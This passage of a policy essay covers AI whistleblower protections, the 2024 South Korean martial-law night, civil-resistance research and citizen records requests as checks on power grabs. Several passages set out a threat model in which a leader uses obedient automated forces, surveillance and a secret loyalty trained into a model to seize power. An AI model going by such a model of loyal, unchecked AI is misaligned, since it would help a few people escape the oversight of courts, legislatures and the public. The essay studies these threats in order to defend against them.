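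A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would do more for the engineer. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades and that courts have applied it without requiring a catastrophe. The engineer might struggle to show that the danger is "specific", because they can't tell from a missing log what the executive is doing. They could also report the hidden account as a security weakness that a foreign spy might exploit. If the company retaliated, the engineer could get their job back and double their lost pay,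 according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the best chance of a vote. A separate House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). An early draft of the package included its own whistleblower protections, so employees could gain or lose by the change, depending on the final wording.

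New York's general law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, and LawAI notes that harm to even one person can be enough. In September 2026 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report "dangerous" as well as potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The engineer could use James's confidential portal. But James's request doesn't widen the legal protection against retaliation, and an engineer employed in California may not be able to rely on New York's law at all.

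New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Mondaq explains that the Attorney General will be able to sue large developers that don't comply. As in California, a worrying practice could then be a breach if it violates a company's published promise about logging. The bill as originally proposed included employee protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, but the general law is safer to rely on.

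To be protected by the EU's Whistleblower Directive, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and keep those models secure, so an unlogged account could plausibly be a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. It protects people who go to the press if an authority fails to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It doesn't override national rules on classified information. It is also much more useful to staff in Europe than to an engineer in San Francisco, and American law offers AI company staff nothing as clear.

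### What happened to people who spoke out

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism, create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and allow staff to go public if other channels failed.

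SB 53 later required an anonymous internal reporting channel, and Grassley's bill addresses the complaint by the letter's signatories that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct. The letter probably helped bring these ideas to legislators' attention, but neither measure clearly protects people who go public.

Jacob Coxon got far more attention with a general warning. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached over 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Within days, the leaders of rival AI companies said it was time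 to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause AI development, but Congress hasn't passed it.

It is hard to say how much lasting effect this had. Coxon thinks the companies "only give lip service to slowing down", and he said in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports. He might have had more influence by staying to do safety research.

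His case is also a poor test of whistleblower protection because he revealed no secrets. He rejects the label "whistleblower" for that reason, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners.

People also questioned Coxon's motives. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, which made him more credible, but he kept his equity in OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a report that a communications firm helped arrange his media appearances, although he had reportedly denied working with third parties. None of this affects whether his warning was correct, but anyone who goes public should expect such questions and disclose financial interests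 and outside help at the start.

The clearest case of someone exposing a specific problem with AI comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A technology fellow joined in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits, and tested an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days per decision. His analysis of 716,000 claims found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the fellow told his supervisor, published a blog post with the department's approval, and then went to the chief technology officer after the department put the tool back into use with the same underlying model.

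The fellow's report led the department to withdraw the tool within four months, in July 2021. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending his contract, and the fellow lost his job that month despite a satisfactory performance rating. An employment board dismissed his appeal. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, a federal appeals court revived the appeal, finding his allegations detailed and well supported enough for the board to hear. The court did not decide whether the department had retaliated.

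The department has since expanded another automation tool. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that errors in collecting evidence rose from over 66,000 in the 2021 fiscal year to over 329,000 in 2026. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and a growing caseload could explain part of the rise. Employees have complained to Congress about the tool.

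### Evidence from corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator (7%). In later research, the same economists estimated that only about a third of large corporate frauds come to light, which very roughly implies that employees expose about 6% of all such frauds.

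Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing considerably. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the US government can receive part of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) provide better evidence that rewards deter fraud. They compared companies newly exposed to the SEC's whistleblower reward programme with companies already subject to similar state laws, and found that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

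Legal 500 notes that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. An employee could still receive a reward under one of two existing programmes if an AI company had lied to a government customer or its investors about who could use its models. But both programmes pay a share of the money the government collects, so they would pay nothing for revealing lawful access to the models.

Retaliation is common. In 82% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who blew the whistle, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were unusually large scandals, so the figure may be lower for minor reports. Among employees who had reported misconduct, the share who said they suffered retaliation rose from 22% in 2013 to 79% in 2020, according to surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American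 nonprofit. That rise is so large that the surveys probably didn't measure the same thing each time.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages the staff who remain.

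### Why a power grab might be harder to expose

A fraud usually leaves a financial trail, and its victims have a reason to complain. A secret power grab might have no obvious victims until it succeeds. It might also need fewer accomplices than a large accounting fraud, so fewer people could report it. Even an honest employee might know only one piece of the plan, such as an account whose activity isn't logged, and have no reason to think it was important.

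Early reports of a power grab are much more valuable than late ones. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2024 that the typical fraud against an employer lasted about 12 months before anyone detected it. Reporting a fraud after a year can still lead to the recovery of money and punishment for the people responsible. After a successful power grab, there might be no independent court to hear the case or protect the person who reported it. But early steps toward a power grab are also more likely to be lawful, and American whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct.

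Several factors would make a power grab easier to expose. Someone has to set up an unlogged account, and training a secret loyalty into a model leaves records in several systems, all of which the plotters would have to alter to hide it. An employee who would ignore minor misconduct, such as a colleague's inflated expenses, might take a great risk to stop a coup. Many AI researchers are also wealthy and can easily find other work, at least while companies still need them, so they can better afford to lose a job than most whistleblowers.

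The fraud evidence therefore supports protecting and rewarding insiders, but not relying on them as the only safeguard. Companies can make early reports less risky for staff by letting them ask about an exemption from logging without accusing anyone. If the engineer could send that question to an independent director as a matter of routine, the director could check the account while the explanation was still uncertain.

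## Refusal by officials, soldiers and the public

Exposing a plot doesn't stop it unless enough people refuse to take part. A soldier can stay in barracks, an official can ask for an order in writing, and a crowd can stand in front of a parliament. Refusals like these helped defeat a self-coup in South Korea in December 2024 within about six hours, faster than a court could have acted. They worked because the president needed people to carry out his orders, but a future leader might be able to use AI instead.

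### How one refusal leads to others

In Singh's account of coups, each officer's best choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that one person in such a situation can change what the whole group does. Suppose 100 officers receive an improper order. One will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse after seeing one refusal, another after seeing two, and so on up to an officer who needs to see 99. The first refusal triggers the second, and in the end all 100 refuse. If the officer who needed to see one refusal instead needs to see two, the first officer refuses and the other 99 obey, although the two groups hold almost the same opinions.

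Real officers don't count refusals so exactly, but the example shows why refusal needs to be visible. An officer who quietly calls in sick doesn't change anyone else's expectations. The example also shows why a leader planning a power grab would first replace the people most likely to refuse.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that blocked his budget and impeached his officials. At a dinner in March 2024 he reportedly said that he would soon declare martial law, which would put the army in charge of civilian life. His defence minister and intelligence chief objected. In September Yoon moved the defence minister to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom Yoon had known since high school. Opposition politicians warned that month that Yoon was preparing martial law, and his office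 called the claim groundless.

Yoon gave most of his cabinet no real chance to object. He called 11 members to his office just before the announcement, and several later testified that he only informed them of his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He failed to call nine others, or told them too late.

Yoon declared martial law on live television at 22:27 on 3 December. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members could end it, so lawmakers had to get 151 votes in the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

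- **22:30 to 23:00.** Kim told senior commanders that he would punish disobedience. Yoon phoned the deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, and told him to help arrest politicians. Hong refused after hearing the names. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked citizens to gather there.
- **23:00 to midnight.** Police closed the gates by 23:04. Lee and the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over a fence, and citizens helped other lawmakers past the police. Since 22:48, special forces had been asking to fly helicopters through restricted airspace, but officers at the Capital Defense Command kept refusing because they didn't know the purpose of the flights. They gave permission at 23:31. The helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:50.
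- **Midnight to 01:00.** Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Soldiers broke windows and got into the building, but not into the main chamber. The session opened at 00:48. At about the same time, according to investigators, Yoon and Kim ordered two commanders to break down the chamber doors and drag the lawmakers out.
- **01:00 to 04:30.** At 01:02 all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. The troops began to leave nine minutes later. Yoon gave in at 04:26, and his cabinet lifted the decree at 04:30.

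### Which acts mattered

The officers' refusal to let the helicopters into the airspace may have been the most valuable act of the night, although they were only raising an ordinary question about paperwork. The first helicopters arrived about 19 minutes after they got permission, so if the officers had agreed at 22:48, soldiers could have landed at around 23:07, nearly two hours before the vote and while many lawmakers were still on their way. When the soldiers did arrive, the staff's barricades held them back for the last few minutes before the vote.

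Soldiers' reluctance also helped. Many said afterwards that their superiors had told them little, and some had heard that the emergency concerned North Korea. Troops on their way to an election commission building stopped at rest areas, and some ate noodles at a convenience store. Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, said he had forbidden issuing live ammunition to individual soldiers and had told them not to enter the chamber, because he judged the order illegal.

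The crowd outside numbered only a few thousand, roughly one South Korean in 10,000. It helped lawmakers get in, and its presence meant soldiers would have had to use force in front of witnesses and cameras. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police with making the quick vote possible.

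Some of the story remains in dispute. Kim testified that he had ordered troops to bring out "agents", which sounds like "lawmakers" in Korean. Much of what the public knows about refusals comes from the people who say they refused, and they had good reason to present themselves well. The national police chief said he ignored a request to track politicians' locations, but his officers had blockaded the Assembly, and Kwak had sent his soldiers there. It is also hard to separate conscience from confusion, because a soldier with unclear orders may move slowly whatever he thinks of them.

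Not everyone refused. A month later, about 200 guards and soldiers stopped investigators who came to Yoon's residence with a warrant for his arrest. The guards had practised forming human chains and put up barbed wire, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*. Investigators returned on 15 January with far more police and a warning that they would arrest anyone who obstructed them. Most of the guards had obeyed while Yoon seemed able to hold out, but stood aside once he no longer seemed able to.

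Yoon lost elite support in a similar way. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and the vote failed. After a week of very large protests, 204 lawmakers, including at least 12 from his party, voted to impeach him. The protests probably contributed, but new evidence about the arrest list also came out that week.

### The trials

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. It found that he had illegally used troops and police to seize control of the legislature, arrest opponents and rule without checks for a "considerable period", according to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*. His lawyers say that the opposition was paralysing the state and that he wanted only to alert the public. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to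 UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

Courts have also found that Yoon sent drones over North Korea's capital to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). His only final prison sentence so far is seven years, for sidelining the cabinet, falsifying the decree and using his guards to resist arrest.

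The convictions of Yoon's subordinates may do more to encourage refusal in future. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports prison terms of 15 years for the prime minister and 30 for Kim. It adds that an appeal court reduced the justice minister's 25-year sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part, reasoning that someone with his career must have known the decree was unconstitutional. Officials who receive a similar order now know that obeying it can also end their careers. But these convictions were possible only because the plot failed, since Yoon would have chosen whom to prosecute if it had succeeded.

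### A self-coup that worked and a slower decline

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and suspending the constitution. Troops surrounded Congress, and the heads of the armed forces publicly supported him. Members of Congress later met in private and swore in a vice-president as president, but hardly anyone with power obeyed him. Foreign governments pressed Fujimori into holding elections for a new assembly, which his supporters won, and he stayed in office until 2000.

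Fujimori had secured the commanders' support beforehand, and polls suggested that most Peruvians approved, because the country faced economic collapse and a brutal insurgency. Yoon was unpopular and had told very few people. National culture doesn't explain the difference, because when another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022, the army and police announced that they would not support him. Congress removed him, and his police escort detained him the same day.

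Turkey's democracy declined gradually, so its citizens never had a single moment at which to refuse. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) traces a decline that began several years after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power in 2003. The media and the opposition were attacked throughout. Attempts to undermine the courts and other institutions came mostly from 2013, after the government had repressed the Gezi Park protests. Attacks on elections followed, mostly around 2018. By the time the government purged the institutions, the groups most able to defend them were already weak.

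Citizens who stop one power grab can strengthen a leader who is carrying out a slower one. When part of the Turkish army attempted a coup on the night of 15 July 2016, many Turks refused to go along with it, and crowds blocked the army's tanks. The coup failed, and Erdoğan then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, far more than could have been involved.

### What research on civil resistance has found

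The best-known evidence on mass refusal comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. According to Commons Library, an archive for campaigners, the study counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

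Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 33% failed, while 26% of the violent ones succeeded and 61% failed. The rest had limited success. Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because they attract more people from more parts of society, which leads to more defections among those the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

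Part of this gap may come from how the cases were collected. Historians are less likely to record a peaceful campaign that police broke up in its first week, so the data may be missing many nonviolent failures. Activists may also choose peaceful methods where they expect to win. Chenoweth replies that the advantage remains after accounting for the type of regime, its military strength and its use of repression, but no dataset can include everything that activists knew when they chose. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the original data left out relevant campaigns and counted some as nonviolent even though crowds had rioted. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) adds that the results depend on trusting accounts of very different movements, written in different languages and for different media.

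Even if the numbers are right, they mostly concern attempts to remove an established government. South Korea's lawmakers had an easier task because they only had to preserve a constitutional order that had been working earlier that day.

Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. At least 40% succeeded in each decade from the 1960s to 2010, with a peak of 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% have succeeded, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This doesn't directly contradict the 34% figure, because it covers only movements for democracy.

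Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on demonstrations, which are quick to arrange online, and less on strikes, which do more damage to a government. Online organising also made activists easier to watch. More than half of the campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Chenoweth gives less weight to the idea that governments have become better at repression. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because better surveillance could be why fewer people turn out.

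### The 3.5% rule

In 2013 Chenoweth pointed out that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The 3.5% rule became popular with activists because it gave them a number to aim for.

Chenoweth has since warned that the figure describes past movements and isn't meant as guidance for new ones. Two campaigns failed despite involving more than 3.5% of the population. The 1962 uprising in Brunei involved about 4%, and the movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 involved around 6%. Bahrain's monarchy survived with the help of troops from neighbouring countries, who had fewer ties to the protesters. The rule is also based on rough crowd estimates and a small number of cases, because few campaigns have ever reached 3.5%.

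Campaigns can also succeed without meeting the threshold, as most successful nonviolent ones have. Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's warning that nobody knows whether the pattern will hold once people deliberately aim for it. Large crowds may form partly because a government is already losing support. On the night of martial law in South Korea, about 1.8 million people would have been needed to meet the threshold. A few thousand were enough because they reached parliament within the first two hours and lawmakers inside had a legal way to end the emergency.

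### How countries have reversed a slow decline

*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021), a V-Dem study, found that only about one in five democracies avoid breaking down once they begin to decline. Later V-Dem work looks more hopeful. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) identified 102 "U-turns" since 1900, in which a country became less democratic and then soon recovered. Of all declines, 52% became U-turns, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. In nine out of ten U-turns, democracy returned to at least its earlier level.

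Both results can be true, because a U-turn can include a period in which democracy broke down completely. The newer study also counts declines in countries that were not democracies to begin with. It requires the recovery to follow soon after the decline, so a country that recovers after 20 years of dictatorship has not made a U-turn by this definition. Both studies use expert ratings, and some recent recoveries may not last.

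These studies show how often countries recover but offer less guidance on what their citizens should do. Laura Gamboa's *Resisting Backsliding* (2022) addresses that by comparing Venezuela under Hugo Chávez with Colombia under Álvaro Uribe. Both presidents were popular and tried to weaken the checks on their power. Venezuela's opposition supported a coup in 2002 and then a long oil strike, and it boycotted the 2005 legislative election. Chávez used the coup to remove disloyal officers and the strike to dismiss about 18,000 oil workers, and the boycott left the opposition with no seats in the legislature. Colombia's opposition stayed in Congress, slowed Uribe's bills and put irregularities on record. In 2010 the Constitutional Court cited such irregularities when it blocked a referendum on letting him seek a third term.

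Gamboa concludes that an opposition should use elections, courts and legislatures while it still can, and that protests outside those institutions work better when they have moderate goals. Attempts to remove an elected president by force or an indefinite strike tend to backfire. The comparison explains persuasively how these tactics backfired, but two countries are too few to show how often they do. Chávez also had enormous oil revenue and faced weaker courts, so he might have won against a more careful opposition, and his opponents may have turned to desperate tactics partly because they were already losing.

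This seems to conflict with Chenoweth's view that strikes are more effective than marches. The difference is largely in the target, since a strike against an unpopular dictator unites people, while a strike to remove a leader whom most voters recently chose may look like an attack on democracy. Cebul similarly argues that leaders who erode democracy often have real support and that protesters can damage the institutions they want to save. Cebul credits nonviolent campaigns with delaying or reversing democratic decline in Ecuador, Georgia, Guatemala, Slovakia and South Korea, and lists El Salvador, Hong Kong, Israel, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Venezuela among the places where they struggled or failed. Both lists are only examples, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

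Colombia's opposition needed about eight years. Its methods are suited to resisting a leader who uses AI to tighten control gradually, but they would be too slow against one who could automate an army within a single term.

### The same night with automated forces

The table repeats the South Korean case for a president who controls automated surveillance and robots that obey him.

| What limited Yoon | Whose cooperation he lacked | What automation could change | Whether the technology exists |
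|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officials didn't help find the politicians on his list | Intelligence officers and police | Software finds their phones, cars and faces | Yes, where a government has access to the data |
| Livestreams and news reports brought people to the Assembly | Staff at broadcasters and internet companies | Filters block the streams, and fake messages tell lawmakers to meet elsewhere | Mostly, but blocking needs control of the networks |
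| Officers refused to open the airspace for 43 minutes | Officers on duty | A system checks that the order is authentic and approves it at once | Yes |
| Lawmakers got past the police | Police at the gates and fences | Cameras identify each lawmaker, and robots block the way | Cameras yes, capable robots no |
| Soldiers did not storm the chamber | Soldiers and their commanders | Robots carry out the order unless their training makes them refuse | No |
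| Troops left after the vote | Commanders | Robots leave only if their instructions recognise the vote | No |
| Guards eventually let investigators arrest him | Bodyguards | Robots go on guarding him | No |

The steps that need only information would fail first. Yoon's opponents had 190 lawmakers in the chamber and needed 151, so he could have prevented the vote by keeping out 40 of them. If he had known exactly where they were at 22:27, a few hundred loyal police could have tried to stop 40 of them at home or on the road. He would still have needed the police to obey, but he would have needed far fewer people than the roughly 1,580 troops he used, and each team would have faced one politician instead of a crowd and cameras.

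The later steps need robots that can search a building and remove people who resist, which armies don't have. Soldiers hesitate to act against a crowd partly because it may include their relatives and neighbours, and a bigger crowd makes that more likely. Robots would not have this reason to hesitate, however big the crowd. AXRP's interview with Davidson argues that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. This makes it very difficult for a president to recruit them for a power grab, but an army of obedient robots would remove that difficulty.

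Strikes would lose force more slowly. South Korea's largest union group called a general strike that night, and the government would have needed those workers in the following weeks to stay in power. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson argued that democracy spread partly because industrial countries benefited from an educated and free population. If AI did most of the work, a ruler would lose that reason to keep the population content. Until then, a ruler who seized power with an automated army could still face a general strike.

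Automation could also make some power grabs harder. Kim's threats would not deter a system instructed to withdraw after a vote of the Assembly, and it would withdraw whether or not others did. Lawmakers could vote remotely if the law allowed it and the network stayed up. Whether automation helped or hindered a power grab would depend on decisions people made years earlier, when they bought the systems, wrote their instructions and tested them. As armies automate, those people have to be the ones who refuse, because there may be nobody at the parliament doors who can.

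### Knowing which orders are unlawful

US military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders. Unless an order is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime, soldiers must presume it is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. If the case comes to a court-martial, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, so a soldier who refuses an order in the honest but mistaken belief that it is unlawful can go to prison. German law is more explicit and forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime.

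American law also forbids agencies to punish civilian federal employees for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, though an employee may have to spend years proving that this protection applies.

These rules are clearest for orders that a plotter would avoid giving. "Fire on the lawmakers" is plainly illegal, but "secure the building" may be lawful, and many of the soldiers in Seoul learned their mission only when they arrived. Besides learning the law, soldiers and officials can prepare to ask who issued an order, under which legal power, for what purpose, and whether they can have it in writing. An honest commander can usually answer these questions. In Seoul, the airspace officers gained 43 minutes because nobody answered theirs.

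Disliking a policy is not a ground for refusing an order, because if soldiers obeyed only the governments they agreed with, the army could overrule the results of elections.

### Agreeing on procedures in advance

A unit can decide before any crisis how it will check whether an emergency is legal and whether it has ended. Soldiers should know which body can lift martial law and where to find an official record of its vote. Verification matters more now that AI can imitate a voice or a face. Kim threatened commanders by video conference, and a future plotter might use a convincing fake of a commander who had never agreed to the plot. Soldiers could detect most such fakes by calling back on a known number and checking a code agreed in person.

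Each headquarters also needs a lawyer officers can reach at night, and a rule against punishing officers who wait a few minutes for advice when lives are not at risk. Commanders can practise this in exercises, including one in which the improper order comes from the top, because people under pressure tend to do what they have done before.

Officers who oversee purchases of automated systems can ask for a test before they accept delivery. Testers would simulate a legislature ending a state of emergency while the head of state orders the operation to continue, and check that the system stops. They would repeat the test after every major update. An officer could refuse to sign for a system that failed, and give a purely technical reason.

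Officials also have to decide whether to resign or to stay and refuse. Resigning can warn the public, but it lets the leader appoint someone more obedient. An official who refuses openly but keeps doing lawful work forces the leader to dismiss them, which takes time and leaves a record. The South Korean minister who objected in March 2024 lost his post without the public learning why, so his objection didn't help anyone else refuse.

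### Using professional networks

In Granovetter's example, the second officer refuses only after learning that the first has. Professional associations can spread news of such refusals. Sudan's associations of doctors, lawyers and other professionals helped organise the protests and strikes that preceded the fall of Omar al-Bashir in 2019. An association of judges, military lawyers or electricity engineers could agree in advance on what its members will refuse to do, such as cut off a newspaper's power without a court order. If many members make the promise together, a leader can't easily single out one of them.

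American service members who doubt an order can get free, independent advice from volunteer lawyers through the Orders Project. Speaking publicly about refusing orders has become riskier. In November 2025, six members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain.

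Soldiers should be especially careful about forming their own networks, because a secret group of officers who have agreed to disobey the president looks like a coup plot and could become one, as in Venezuela in 2002. Open training through military schools and legal offices avoids most of that danger, as does a narrow promise to refuse certain unlawful acts and never to seize a building or remove a leader themselves.

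## Monitoring, lobbying and lawsuits by citizens

People who don't work for a government, an army or an AI company have no orders to refuse and usually no secrets to report, but they can request public records, contact legislators, vote, support reporters and go to court. Any of these actions may change a rule, get an existing rule enforced, or change the balance of power, meaning what people and institutions are able to do regardless of the rules. For example, a law requiring AI audits changes a rule, and a journalist who shows that police ignored a limit may get it enforced. Buying an army's AI from two independent developers instead of one changes the balance of power. Only enforcement or a lack of means will stop a leader who is willing to break rules.

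### Finding out what a government has bought

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records, and every state has a similar law. A request should name particular documents, such as the contract for an AI system and the policy on using it, because an agency can easily delay or reject a request for "everything about AI". Small requests often cost nothing.

The main drawback of public records requests is delay. Federal agencies must respond within 20 business days, but some take much longer. In early 2026, Student Defense, a legal group that represents students, asked the Department of Education how it uses AI to write regulations and handle student-aid complaints. The group was still waiting for answers after about three months, and it sued. A conservative group, Americans for Prosperity, described a similar delay under President Biden. According to its *AFP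 Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024), its foundation sued after nearly two months without a response about Biden's order on AI. Requests this slow can expose gradual backsliding, but they would be little use against a plot that took a few months.

Some records are available immediately. The website USAspending lists federal contracts, and comparing an agency's AI inventories from different years shows which uses are new. Federal court files cost 10 cents a page, and volunteers share many of them free through the RECAP archive. Court files are especially valuable because they can contain evidence from private companies, which public-records laws don't cover.

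There is good evidence that publishing such findings can affect elections. Brazil's government audited how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with those whose audits came out afterwards. Where auditors had found two violations, publication before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by more if the town had a local radio station. But in 2019 Thad Dunning and colleagues reported that, in coordinated experiments in several countries, giving voters information about their politicians had no effect on average. The Brazilian findings came from official auditors and reached people through news they already followed. A citizen with documents will therefore probably achieve more by taking them to an established newsroom than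 by posting them online, and people with no time to investigate can subscribe or donate to one.

### From a suspicion to a published finding

In this invented example, a resident of a medium-sized city suspects that the police are using AI to help with immigration enforcement, which a city policy forbids.

1. **Free records.** The resident searches council minutes and the city's list of payments, and finds $90,000 a year going to a company whose AI cameras read licence plates. This takes an evening.
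2. **The request.** The resident asks for the contract, the police policy, a list of outside agencies with access, and the log of searches for March. The request covers each search's date, agency and stated reason but leaves out the plate numbers, so the police can't refuse on the ground of drivers' privacy.
3. **The appeal.** The police release the contract but withhold the log, saying that it would harm investigations. The resident appeals, offers to accept the log without case numbers, and receives 4,000 entries ten weeks after the first request.
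4. **The count.** The resident and a friend separately mark every search that gives immigration as its reason. They agree on 41.
5. **The reply.** A local reporter sends those 41 entries to the police chief and allows a week for an answer. The chief shows that 12 belonged to a drug case run jointly with immigration agents.
6. **The story.** The newspaper reports that 29 searches in March appear to have broken the policy, and publishes the log so that others can check. It doesn't claim that the police chief ordered the searches, because nothing in the log shows that.

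The work might take 40 hours, spread over four months. If the police had refused the appeal, the resident would have needed a lawyer. Many states make the agency pay the legal fees of a requester who wins.

In a similar real case in 2025, the news site 404 Media used search logs from a national network of licence-plate cameras run by the company Flock, which researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs showed that local officers around the country had searched the network for immigration purposes. Illinois officials then audited Flock. In August they announced that Flock had given a federal border agency access to Illinois data in breach of state law, and the company paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. Several cities also dropped the cameras. The records led officials to enforce an existing rule within three months, though Flock continued to operate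 in thousands of other communities.

### What happened to local limits on police surveillance

City councils are easier to influence than Congress. More than 20 American cities and counties require police to get approval from elected officials before acquiring surveillance technology, and some have banned facial recognition.

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major city to ban police use of facial recognition. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 such searches after their city's ban. In March 2024, San Francisco voters also loosened the city's wider surveillance rules by approving a measure that lets police try new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval.

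New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022, allowing searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 the *Post* revealed that police had received live alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned the faces of everyone who passed. The police chief had paused the alerts the month before.

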